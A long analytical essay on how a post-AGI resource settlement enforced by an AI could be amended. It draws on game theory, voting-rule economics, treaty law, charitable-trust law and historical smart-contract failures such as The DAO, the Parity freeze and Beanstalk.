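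The enforcer could refuse any change that a party obtained by a threat. Similarly, courts can release people from agreements they made under duress. If B knew that the enforcer would always refuse, it would have nothing to gain from the threat and would probably keep its 5 units. The rule would hurt A if B had already built a machine that would carry out the threat anyway, because A would lose the planet when it would rather have given in.

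Deciding what counts as a threat is much harder. Suppose B wants to mine a planet for ore worth 5 units to B, and mining would destroy the planet. If A pays B 10 units to leave it alone, both are better off, and an enforcer that blocked the deal would cause a planet worth 20 units to be destroyed for 5 units of ore. Yet an extortionist could demand the same payment and destroy the same planet if A refused. The difference is whether B would have mined the planet if A had no way of paying.

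An enforcer could look for evidence that B really wants the ore, such as mining plans B drew up before it learned how much A loved the planet. But B could draw up plans in advance to mine everything A might care about. It could even create AI systems that sincerely wanted the ore, so that its refusal to stop without compensation would no longer be a bluff.

Vetoes raise the same problem. Suppose A won't vote to lift the ban on solar collectors unless it gets 18 of the 20 new units. Most people would call this a hard bargain, because B would still gain 2 and A is only withholding its vote. They might call the same refusal a threat if the ban were leaving B's people short of food.

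## Why does an easier amendment rule reopen the fight over the division?

When every party must agree to a change, any one of them can demand concessions in return for its vote. A settlement with three or more parties could address this by letting a majority change its terms. If a surveying error gave A too much territory, the others could then correct it over A's objection, but they could also take territory from A when there had been no error.

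### Why no division survives a majority vote

Suppose A, B and C divide one unit, and any two of them can vote in a new division at any time. They begin with a third each. A proposes to B that they take half each and leave C with nothing, and both vote for it because they gain. C now has nothing, so it offers B three-quarters and asks for only a quarter. B accepts. Now A has nothing, and it offers C a half.

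| Division | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| A's offer to B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| C's offer to B | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | B and C |
| A's offer to C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | A and C |

If three parties can change the division by majority vote, the fight over it could go on forever. In any division at least one party holds something, and the other two can vote to take it and share it. Requiring a larger majority only limits how much a coalition can take at once. If ten parties need nine votes to change the division, any nine of them can still take the tenth's share.

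In game theory, a division is in the "core" if no group could make all its members better off by rejecting it. *The Core*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the general result for games in which a winning coalition takes the whole prize and a losing one gets nothing. The core is empty unless at least one player has a veto. If some players have vetoes, the core contains only divisions that give everyone else nothing.

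Their example is a parliament in which four political parties with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats divide $100 million. If a division needs 51 votes to pass, some coalition can always get more by voting for a different one. If it needs 80, the two largest parties each have a veto, and any split of the money between them is stable, but the small parties get nothing. A settlement that gave vetoes only to the United States and China might therefore become stable only after the two had taken everyone else's share. If every party has a veto, every division is stable, including a mistaken one.

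The result assumes that units can move freely between parties, that each party cares only about its own share, and that any group can form a coalition without effort or expense. It shows that every division could be overturned by some coalition, but not that the parties will keep overturning them. Diermeier and Egorov describe a model in which players without vetoes protect each other, because each expects that taking from one of them will eventually hurt the rest.

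The three-party game shows why that can be sensible. If B joins A against C, B gets half the unit now but might be left out in later votes. Suppose two parties chosen at random split the unit equally in each later round. B's average share in those rounds is still a third, so it has taken on risk for no lasting gain. If B's utility is the square root of its share, it gains about 0.13 now and loses about 0.11 on average in every later round, compared with keeping equal thirds. A party that cares about two or more later rounds should refuse A's offer if it expects the others to refuse such offers too.

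A and B might vote to take C's share and abolish the revision clause in the same amendment. The enforcer, which nobody can remove, would then defend the new division against any later vote. The founders could prevent that by making the clause unamendable, but then nobody could fix a mistake in it.

Diermeier and Egorov also find that adding formal protection can weaken informal protection. Suppose two rich parties and three poorer ones vote by majority. The poorer three can block a change only if they all vote together, so each has reason to defend the others. If the founders raise the requirement from three votes to four, any two parties can block a change. Two of the poorer parties can then safely help the rich ones take the third's share, because the two can still block any change that would hurt either of them.

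### Grabs written as technical changes

The founders might forbid votes on shares and allow votes only on technical terms. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed how this can go wrong in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, three people pay for road repairs out of a common tax. Say each starts with 4 units, and repairs return only five-sixths of their cost. Two of them vote to tax away all 12 units and spend them on their own roads. They get benefits worth 5 units each, the third gets nothing, and the group loses 2 units on roads that didn't need repair.

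The two started with 8 units between them, so they would vote for any project that gave them more than 8, even if it wasted up to a third of the total. If they could take the third person's money directly, they would have 6 units each and waste nothing. The third person could also pay them to drop the project. Buchanan and Tullock get the wasteful result only by ruling out both direct transfers and side payments.

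If voting over shares is banned, a majority could therefore still take them in more wasteful ways. A and B might declare a type of reactor unsafe because only C uses it, or switch the unit of account from energy to galaxies when C's galaxies are large and few. Either change would look like a correction that the clause was meant to allow.

### How many votes should a change need?

Buchanan and Tullock accepted that some decisions should require less than unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the book, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The more votes a decision needs, the less often others can impose something on her, and under unanimity they never can. But agreement also takes longer to reach, and the difficulty caused by holdouts rises sharply near unanimity. She should choose the rule that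 minimizes the combined burden of imposed decisions and reaching agreement. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call the time and effort of reaching agreement the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

They think the best rule for changing property rights is close to unanimity, because a person can lose so much when she is outvoted on what she owns. They give the example of a town that wants to change the permitted use of a piece of land and may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. A settlement over future resources consists largely of property rights, so their argument favours a demanding amendment rule for most of its terms.

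Aghion and Bolton (2003), in *Incomplete Social Contracts*, are more favorable to majority voting. They also ask what rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who will gain from later decisions. They conclude that some form of majority rule generally beats unanimity when compensating the losers wastes resources. The best threshold balances protection for minorities against flexibility.

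Suppose a correction would bring seven of ten parties 10 units each and make the other three lose 15 each, for a net gain of 25. Half of any payment between parties is lost, so the winners must give up 30 units for a loser to receive 15. Compensating all three losers would take 90 units, and the winners gain only 70, so the correction fails under unanimity. If it needs only seven votes, it passes without any payment.

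But seven parties could use the same rule to take 20 units from each of the other three. Half of those 60 units would be lost as well. The table shows what each rule means for a party that doesn't know which side it will be on, assuming that a coalition wins over only as many parties as it needs.

| Votes required | Average effect of the correction | Average effect of a grab |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.5 | −4 |
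| 7 | +2.5 | −3 |
| 8 | +1 | −2 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0, as it fails | 0, as it fails |

Requiring seven votes is best if the parties expect fewer than five grabs for every six corrections, and unanimity is best if they expect more. Requiring eight or nine votes is never best, because the winners waste so much buying the extra votes. If nine votes are required, the correction passes even though it leaves the ten parties worse off in total.

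Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, makes a related criticism of Buchanan and Tullock. Their model gives a single best majority between the extremes only if the total cost curve has a particular shape. With other shapes, the best choice may be unanimity or no collective decision at all, or several majorities may be equally good. Founders who disagreed about how often grabs would happen could therefore use the same method and recommend very different rules.

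The parties would also have trouble choosing a rule as if they didn't know their own positions. A small power with few allies can guess that it will often be in the minority, so a good average result across all ten parties would not reassure it.

International organisations have another reason to prefer unanimity. Maggi and Morelli (2003) point out that most models of voting assume someone will enforce the result, but nobody can force a sovereign state to accept a vote it has lost. When they drop that assumption, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. An AI enforcer would make the assumption true. It could make majority decisions work between rival powers for the first time, but it would also take away a losing state's last defence, which is to ignore the vote.

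When there are only two parties, either both must agree to an amendment or one can impose it alone. Two rival powers that want an easier rule than mutual consent therefore have to bring in outsiders, reopen the terms at a fixed time, or give weight to something other than consent, such as strength.

### Racing to the reopening date

In the original example, the United States and China split 10,000 units evenly because each had an even chance of winning everything in a fight, and the loser would keep 1 unit. Suppose they agree to renegotiate the division after 20 years, with no terms in force until they reach a new deal. By then, one of them has a 95% chance of winning a fight. On the original assumptions, the weaker country would settle for fewer than 2 units, but the stronger one will accept no less than about 6,310, so an even split is no longer possible.

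Both powers can foresee that the division will be reopened. Suppose either power can spend 1,000 units on an arms programme that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95% if its rival does nothing. If both spend the money, the odds stay even. When the division is reopened, each power receives the least it would accept plus half of what remains.

| Before the reopening | Power that arms ends with | Power that doesn't arm ends with |
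|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | | 5,000 |
| One arms | 7,154 | 1,846 |
| Both arm | 4,000 | |

Each power ends up with more by arming, whatever its rival does. So both arm, and each finishes 1,000 units poorer than if they had never agreed to reopen the terms. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns of the same arms race when a deal is about to expire, and adds that the race might cause the original deal to break down.

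The power that expects to fall behind might also attack early. A stronger bargainer could take nearly all of the surplus and leave its rival with little more than 1.6 units. A fight today, at even odds, is worth as much to that rival as a guaranteed 100 units, so it does better to fight now if it expects less than 100 at the reopening. A promise of moderation from the rising power would be subject to the defection problem.

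The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and fights over things that confer power. An intelligence explosion could shift power faster than anything in the history available to them.

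All of this depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the enforcer kept the peace during the negotiations, the stronger power could not credibly threaten to fight. If the old terms also stayed in force until both sides agreed on new ones, the weaker power could refuse to accept less than 5,000 units, and neither would gain by building weapons for the talks. But then the reopening date would add almost nothing to a clause that lets the parties change the terms by mutual consent at any time.

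An enforcer could also make the division depend on power again without allowing any violence. If the clause required it to adjust each party's share to its population, industrial output or computing capacity, the parties would race to increase whichever measure the clause used. They might even build minds or factories they had no other use for.

### Emergencies that parties can bring about

The founders could leave the division alone in normal times and reopen it only in an emergency. Maurice Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) studies a clause of this kind. A government promises to keep its currency at a fixed value, but it can devalue in a severe slump if it is willing to accept the political damage. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves against rising prices. Those wages lead to job losses, and defending the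 currency may then do the government more harm than devaluing, even though it might have kept its promise if everyone had expected it to.

The escape clause can therefore encourage the speculative attack that triggers it. People would have less reason to expect a devaluation if the promise had no escape clause, but a government in a real slump could not then devalue to relieve it.

A settlement could produce the same kind of panic. Suppose ten parties each keep 10 units of energy in a common reserve, and the enforcer suspends withdrawals and reopens the terms if the reserve falls below 60. In a normal year, two parties withdraw their units and 80 remain. But suppose that one year a rumour spreads that a suspension is coming. Five parties withdraw their units while they still can, the reserve drops from 100 to 50, and the enforcer suspends withdrawals. The five that waited can't reach their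 energy, so the others were right to panic, even though nothing had been wrong with the reserve.

A party that expected to gain from new terms could also cause the emergency on purpose. The enforcer might catch a saboteur and deny it any benefit from the reopening, but that would not stop a panic in which each party was only protecting itself.

### Votes weighted by bargaining clout

In *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, the United States and China can each see how the other trains its AI systems. Each can also destroy the other's computing hardware, but would lose its own as a result. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The scenario predicts that nations will ban whatever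 most of them consider unsafe, with the majority "weighted by bargaining clout".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in 2026, objects that this is only a channel for using force with better information, whereas agreements are supposed to leave less to bargain over. The critic's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to give results that differ from what raw power would dictate. A government about to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know how the two would resolve disagreements before anyone started destroying hardware. The critic sees little reason to expect wise decisions from such a process, and doubts that a tiebreaker would be easy to add, since any that was acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

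Someone from the scenario's side replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better structure. This person thought even a loose arrangement in which nations improvise case by case would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the looseness itself would discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, but there is no equally clear signal of a dangerous advance in AI. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might also destroy everyone's hardware just to get ahead.

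In the scenario, clout is a prediction about how bargaining will turn out, not a proposal for a formal voting rule. The scenario's defenders are also right to compare the deal with having no deal. But the critic's objection is stronger if the same process governs a permanent division, because a party can use its clout in one vote to gain more clout in the next.

Suppose the United States has 45% of the clout, China 40%, and all other countries, acting together, 15%. Any two of these blocs form a majority, so the smallest matters as much to a coalition as the largest, and a vote on shares would repeat the three-party game. If the United States passed 50%, it would have a majority alone. It could get there by persuading the smaller countries to ban the technique that China is best at, perhaps for sincere safety reasons. Foreseeing this, China would have reason to oppose the ban even if the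 technique really was dangerous.

### Corrections only

The founders would like a rule that admits only real corrections, but an amendment's text usually won't show whether it is one. Suppose A holds 70 units and B holds 30, and B proposes 50 each, claiming that the original survey was wrong. The amendment is a correction if B is right about the survey and a grab for 20 of A's units otherwise.

A rule against amendments that benefit whoever proposes them would stop B from taking more than its share. It would also stop B from correcting a real error that hurts B, even though B is the party most likely to notice the error and try to fix it. The founders could let a neutral party propose the amendment, but somebody would still have to check the survey. Measuring the territory again might show whether the survey was wrong, but measurement can't settle other disputes, such as whether a copied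 mind is a person.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests making bad early deals easier to void but leaves open who would decide and by what standard. Whoever judged the survey would decide who owns the disputed 20 units, so A and B would each want to choose the judge.

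## What has happened when software enforced agreements that were hard to override?

Nobody has built an AI to enforce a settlement, but people have trusted simpler programs to enforce agreements without a judge. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on thousands of computers. It can hold money, and it pays out whenever someone meets the conditions in its code. No bank or court has to approve the payment, and even the programmers can't stop it unless they gave themselves a way to do so.

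Smart contracts are the closest existing thing to a faithful enforcer because they carry out their terms exactly, including any mistakes. The best-known failures happened on Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Its members bought tokens with ether and voted on what to fund. By June 2016 it held roughly 12 million ether, about a seventh of all ether. Under its published terms, the code took priority over any explanation in words.

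On June 17 an attacker began to drain the fund. Members could withdraw their money by splitting off a new fund, and a flaw in the code let the attacker withdraw the same money many times in a single transaction. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016), an index page from a research blog, puts the loss at more than $50 million.

The code also kept the attacker from withdrawing anything from the new fund for 27 days. In Bitcoin Magazine's *The Ethereum Community Debates Soft Fork to Blacklist Funds*, Peter Van Valkenburgh of the research group Coin Center welcomed the delay because it gave people time to decide what to do. The first plan was for miners, who ran the computers that added entries to the ledger, to freeze the money by refusing any transaction that moved it. Researchers at Hacking Distributed then found that the freeze would open the network to a different attack, and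 urged a faster decision on a more drastic remedy.

That remedy was a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only on computers whose owners install it. It would move the fund's ether into a new contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, was reluctant to choose, and Wilcke (2016) wrote on its behalf in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one". A public vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would decide whether the Foundation's software adopted the fork by default.

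Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87% of the ether in the vote was for the fork at the last count. Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin* puts turnout at only 4.5%, so holders of about 4% of all ether voted for it.

Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork took place on July 20, with about 85% of miners on the new version. Some miners joined reluctantly. In Ethpool, a group of miners who shared their earnings, 65% of the vote went against the fork, but the pool supported it because the other big pools had chosen it and Ethpool didn't want to mine a ledger that everyone else might abandon.

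A minority kept the old ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether, and named it Ethereum Classic. They quoted Ethereum's original promise of "applications that run exactly as programmed" in their founding declaration, and argued that if a majority could reverse one valid transaction, it could reverse any of them. They also argued that nobody could decide for everyone which payments were wrong, because people around the world have different laws and beliefs. They called the vote unrepresentative and complained that its organisers had described it as unofficial until a day before the decision.

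People on the other side thought the attacker had plainly taken money that The DAO's members never meant to give away. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) adds a reason that had little to do with fairness. Ethereum planned to switch to a system in which people's influence over the ledger would depend on how much ether they owned. The attacker had about 5% of all ether, so the mistake could have given them lasting power over the network.

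Five years after the fork, Ethereum was still the second most valuable cryptocurrency, though critics had warned that the fork would be disastrous for its reputation. Ethereum Classic has also survived, on a much smaller scale.

The flaw was a drafting error that favoured one party, the attacker, who would have vetoed any correction that needed everyone's consent. The members recovered their money only because people outside the contract could overrule it.

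### The Parity freeze

Parity Technologies, a company that writes Ethereum software, offered wallets that required several people to approve each payment. The newer ones all relied on a single shared program. On November 6, 2017, a user with the name devops199 took ownership of that program, apparently believing it was an ordinary wallet, and deleted it. The deletion blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, according to Parity's post-mortem, as quoted by the security company Sophos. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, someone had pointed out the weakness in August and recommended a precaution that would have prevented the accident, but Parity had not acted on it.

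A month later the ether was worth about $240 million. Returning it looked much easier than reversing the attack on The DAO, because nobody had stolen anything. In the discussion of *EIP-999*, one of the proposals to release it, a supporter of recovery wrote that ownership was "absolutely clear" and that no ether would have to move.

Parity first suggested changing a general rule of Ethereum so that the creator of any deleted contract could put new code in its place. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) objected that people had written and checked their contracts assuming that code could be deleted but never changed. Under the new rule, someone could delete a contract that other people relied on and replace it with one that took their deposits. The researchers compared the rule change to replacing a car's operating system without retesting everything that runs on it. They suggested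 a separate, optional fork for a specific list of contracts after a long public review, and took no position on whether people should adopt it.

Two narrower proposals followed in 2018. In February, *EIP-867* (Phifer, Levy and Youngblom, 2018) set out a standard format for requests to recover lost funds. In April, *EIP-999* proposed restoring only Parity's deleted program. Its author observed that people rejected EIP-867 on the grounds that recoveries should be rare exceptions, then rejected EIP-999 on the grounds that everyone should be able to recover lost money.

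A commenter divided the community into four groups by which of the two proposals they would accept. The invented numbers below show how both proposals could fail even if most people wanted the owners to get their money back.

| Voters | What they want | Vote on a general procedure | Vote on a Parity exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No recoveries | No | No |
| 25 | Recovery only if everyone can apply | Yes | No |
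| 25 | Recovery only as a single exception | No | Yes |
| 20 | Recovery by either route | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | | 45 in favour | 45 in favour |

The vote on *EIP-999* was close. Bitcoinist gives 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 for "don't care", apparently counting voters rather than the ether they held. The owners of the blocked wallets could vote with their frozen ether. Parity then said it had no intention of splitting the network over the proposal, according to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*.

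Many opponents worried more about the recoveries that might follow than about this one. Some had lost ether through their own mistakes and had waited longer, and they asked why Parity's customers should come first. Others warned that if the community could grant such requests, people with a lot of money at stake would have reason to bribe developers or manipulate public opinion. One thought a bailout would reward sloppy work, since Parity had not had a formal outside audit when it changed code that guarded hundreds of millions of dollars.

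An opponent argued in the *EIP-999* discussion that releasing the ether would take hundreds of millions of dollars in value from existing holders. The frozen ether was about 0.5% of the total. If its return left the combined value of all usable ether unchanged, a person with $1,000 of ether would lose about $5. But on the same assumption, that person had gained the $5 only because of the accident.

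The DAO's members were better placed to get a rescue than Parity's customers. Their fund held about a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the community had a stake in the rescue. They also had an attacker to stop before a deadline. Parity's customers owned half a percent of all ether, and waiting would not make their situation worse.

A correction that hurts almost nobody can therefore fail because people fear the next change, even when no rule requires unanimity. *EIP-XXXX*, a later proposal, still sought to restore the wallets and warned that a planned change to how Ethereum stores code would make this harder.

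### Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, let depositors vote on changes to its code, with voting power that depended on their deposits. An emergency procedure put a change into effect after only a day if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

On April 17, 2022, someone used borrowed money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in a fund, approved a proposal that handed over its assets, and repaid the loan, all within seconds. The attacker kept close to $80 million. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody stopped it.

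The founders of a settlement might require a two-thirds vote to change it, because a newcomer would then need twice as many votes as everyone else combined. This protects them only if votes are expensive to acquire, and Beanstalk's attacker needed a two-thirds majority for just a moment. The code counted the votes correctly and carried out the result, so the attacker captured the system through a revision clause that was working.

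Slower purchases can have the same effect. In February 2022 a member of Build Finance, a fund for new ventures, accumulated enough voting tokens to take it over. A first proposal to grant the power to issue new tokens failed, but a second passed. The member then created more than a billion tokens and sold off the fund's holdings. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) treats large token holders as a general weakness of such organisations, because their interests can differ from those of ordinary users.

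A settlement could stop parties from selling or lending their votes, but if every copied mind had a vote, a party could still gain votes by making more copies.

### Repairs that bring new risks

Within days of the attack on The DAO, a lawyer writing for Hacking Distributed argued that smart contracts need escape hatches, and many now have them. Users of an upgradeable contract send their requests to a fixed address, which passes them to a second program containing the current rules. Whoever controls upgrades can replace the second program without asking users to move their money. Morriss (2023) explains in *EIP-6913* that developers use this design to improve a contract later or to put off decisions.

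An upgrade of this kind would have solved Parity's problem quickly by pointing the wallets to a new copy of the deleted program, but the wallets' design gave their owners no way to do it. Whoever controls the upgrades can also install rules that take everyone's money, so users of an upgradeable contract have to trust that controller as well as the current code.

Many projects therefore make upgrades wait for some days after approval, so that users can read them and leave if they object. The delay also slows honest repairs. If every change takes a week, a thief who is using a flaw to drain a fund can continue for at least a week before anyone can fix it.

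A delay is also useless if the change that takes effect isn't the one people reviewed. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) describes an attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Its members approved a harmless proposal, and the attacker altered its contents before it took effect. The same study found that more than 99% of the programs that proposals call on are open to inspection, so members can usually read what they are voting on. But they also need to know that it can't change after the vote.

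Other projects let a small council act in an emergency, since a handful of people can move faster than thousands of voters. Beanstalk, for example, gave a small group of keyholders the power to carry out changes after the attack. In a council of nine where any five can act together, if each member has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is less than one in a thousand. But if all nine keep their keys on the same company's computers, a thief with a 10% chance of breaking in has a 10% chance of controlling the council.

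A council that can only pause a contract is safer than one that can rewrite it, because it could block a hostile proposal like the one used against Beanstalk but could not take the money. However, a corrupt council could keep the contract paused and demand payment to restart it.

Founders can also limit the damage from any one mistake. On the day of the attack on The DAO, Vitalik Buterin's *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) advised programmers to keep less than about $10 million in most contracts until they had more experience or better tools. The Parity accident exposed a gap in this advice, since its 587 wallets held an average of only about $410,000 each but all depended on the same program. The proposal to put a nightwatchman in every star system has a similar weakness, because separate enforcers running the same flawed code would all make the same mistake.

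### What an AI enforcer would change

Ethereum's users could disagree about The DAO without either side having to submit. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had ether before the fork had the same amount on both ledgers afterward and could choose which to use. The ether on the two ledgers didn't keep the same value, but neither group had to destroy the other's records. This solution wouldn't work for a dispute over who owns a galaxy, because the two parties can't each keep a copy of it.

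Being able to leave also makes it easier for people to accept a majority's decision. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) includes an interview with someone who helps run several blockchains and accepts changes that win two-thirds of the voting power. The operator thinks it is right to recover money after a hack if possible, and says that anyone who disagrees "can always exit". The operator has never left a blockchain over such a dispute. This is only one person's account, and the operator admits that being outvoted on something important would be "tricky". An outvoted party could not leave a settlement that covered all reachable space.

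The DAO's members got their money back because enough people installed new software and ignored the contract's result. If an AI that nobody could remove had guarded the ledger and accepted only changes made under The DAO's own terms, it would also have blocked this remedy, and the attacker would have kept the ether. Parity's customers would have been no worse off, since they never got their money back.

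The sums were tiny compared with the resources of a star system, and most people who lost money could carry on with their lives. Larger stakes would give the parties more reason to check a settlement before signing it, but they would also make a flaw far more valuable to anyone who found it. A party that lost its whole share might not be able to recover.

An AI enforcer could be much better than these programs at understanding its own actions. The DAO's code couldn't detect that its authors hadn't meant it to pay someone repeatedly for the same tokens, and Beanstalk's code counted a vote bought with a momentary loan like any other. An AI could probably have spotted both problems immediately. But to stop either payment, it would have needed permission to put the authors' purpose ahead of the terms they had written.

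## Could a court or an AI judge correct terms by their purpose?

Judges are sometimes allowed to depart from written terms, which The DAO's code did not permit. They can release a state from a treaty because circumstances have changed, or redirect a charitable gift that can no longer be carried out. If a settlement gave a judge similar powers, a party that gained from a mistake could no longer veto the correction, and a majority could no longer vote to take another party's share. But courts use these powers very rarely, and some of their reasons would also apply to an AI judge.

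### Treaties and changed circumstances

Article 62 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state leave a treaty because of a change in circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change it caused by breaking its own obligations.

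The article does not apply to a treaty that "establishes a boundary", presumably because states would otherwise find reasons to reopen disputes over their borders. A settlement over space might consist largely of boundaries. Lawyers have disagreed about what counts as a boundary, and in one debate recorded by the United Nations they discussed whether the word covers lines other than traditional state borders, such as those in the law of the sea. The exception might protect a line through space that divided the galaxies between A and B, but if they divided the galaxies by energy instead, there might be no boundary to protect.

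Article 48 lets a state withdraw its consent if it relied on a false belief about the facts, unless it helped to cause the error or had warning of it. Spain and Portugal could not have used this rule over the Moluccas in 1529, because both kings knew that the longitude was uncertain. The rule would also have been little use to the negotiators of the Colorado River Compact if, as Kuhn and Fleck argue, they ignored lower estimates of the river's flow.

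A state that wins under these articles can leave the treaty, or sometimes just a single separable clause, but it can't have the terms corrected. These rules could remove a mistaken ban on solar collectors, but no judge could use them to turn a 70/30 division into an even one.

A fishing dispute between Iceland and Britain tested the rule on changed circumstances. In 1961 Britain recognised an exclusive Icelandic fishing zone of 12 miles. In return, Iceland promised six months' notice before extending the zone and agreed that either country could take a dispute about an extension to the International Court of Justice. Iceland later announced a 50-mile zone. Britain sued in 1972, and Iceland refused to appear. Its government had argued that most countries now accepted 12-mile zones, so it no longer owed Britain anything for recognising one. It also said that heavier fishing around its coast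 had changed the circumstances.

In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1973), the International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to 1 that it could hear the dispute. Iceland had already received its benefits from the bargain. Heavier fishing might bear on whether Iceland could extend its zone, but it had not changed Iceland's promise to let the Court decide. The judges added that they would also decide any claim that their authority had lapsed.

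A settlement would need a similar rule, since a party that could dismiss the judge by claiming changed circumstances could escape every other term too. However, the rule makes a bad choice of judge very hard to undo. Iceland ignored the Court, and in 1976, after more clashes at sea, Britain accepted a 200-mile zone. Coastal states around the world now claim zones that wide. An enforcer that obeyed the Court would have held Iceland to its promise while the law changed everywhere else.

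The other leading case concerned a joint system of dams on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty in 1977 to build and run. It was to have a large power station at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. After fierce criticism at home, Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and then abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia had almost finished its part, so it built a smaller version of the system alone. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. That October, Czechoslovakia began to dam the river, and it took 80 to 90% of the water for its own use before returning it downstream.

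In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary argued that circumstances had changed because its politics had been transformed, the project looked less profitable, and environmental science and law had advanced. The judges rejected the argument, holding that the political system had not been an essential basis for a treaty about electricity, floods and shipping, and that the fall in expected profits was not large enough to transform the parties' obligations.

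The judges' answer on the environment matters most for settlements. The treaty required both countries to protect water quality and nature, and they could have used those articles to adapt the project as knowledge improved. New environmental knowledge was therefore not "completely unforeseen". By 11 votes to 4, the judges found that Hungary had not ended the treaty. They also found that both countries had broken the treaty but that these breaches had not ended it either, and they ordered the two countries to negotiate.

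So a clause that allowed for revision helped to defeat the party that wanted to leave. The same could happen under a settlement with a weak revision clause, such as one that requires both parties' consent. A can block a correction, and when B goes to the judge, A can point out that the settlement already has a procedure for change. Hungary was in much the same position, because the environmental articles worked only by agreement and each country had insisted on conditions that the other refused.

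The judges defended their strictness by arguing that treaties need to be stable and that states should be able to plead changed circumstances only in exceptional cases. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on how countries may leave an energy treaty, describes the rule in the same way. Some circumstance always changes, so under a looser rule any state that regretted a treaty could find a change to plead.

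Treaty law goes further in correcting moral error. Under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a new "peremptory norm", a rule that the community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The ban on slavery is a standard example. If two states had signed a treaty to protect slavery before that ban existed, the ban would have voided the treaty even if both states still wanted it. None of the voting rules can protect outsiders in this way. But Article 64 relies on a wider community of states whose views can change, and a settlement that bound every power would have no such community outside it.

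### The Buck Trust

Courts have more freedom with charitable gifts, because they can rewrite the terms instead of only cancelling them. This doctrine is called cy pres, from the French for "as near as possible". According to the article *Beyond Donor Intent*, English courts developed it because society changes in ways that donors can't foresee, and restrictions that once made sense become wasteful. Somebody has to prove that the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable, and the court then chooses a new purpose close to it.

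Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left stock in a small oil company, Belridge Oil, to support the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) gives the stock's value at the time as $7.6 million, while Dale (1987) reports that the tax authorities put it at about $11.7 million. The stock then soared, and by 1986 the trust held about $420 million. Marin was by then the second wealthiest county in the United States.

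The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court in 1984 to lift the restriction that limited spending to Marin, and 46 non-profit groups joined its side. The Los Angeles Times (1986) framed the question as whether Buck would have left all that stock to one rich county if she had known what it was worth.

The case depended on the meaning of "impracticable". Marin could still spend the money, even if poorer counties nearby needed it more. The judge excluded evidence about those counties' needs (the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*) and kept the money in Marin. By the time he issued his decision in August 1986, the two sides had largely settled. The San Francisco Foundation agreed to hand the trust to a new body based in Marin and received more than $6 million for legal fees and the handover (the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached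 in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*). Nobody appealed, and Dale (1987) notes in *The Buck Trust* that the case left the law as it was.

The gift did become somewhat broader. The judge later held hearings on 21 proposals for major projects that would benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*.

Buck's lawyer, John Cook, gave evidence that supports the ruling, even though it looks perverse if the point of charity is to help people who need it. The San Francisco Foundation had a "variance power", which allowed it to depart from donors' instructions more freely than cy pres did. Cook testified that he had never heard of this power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. If a court readily improves people's terms, they may stop entrusting it with anything. Rival powers would be at least as wary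 of a judge who might redistribute their shares.

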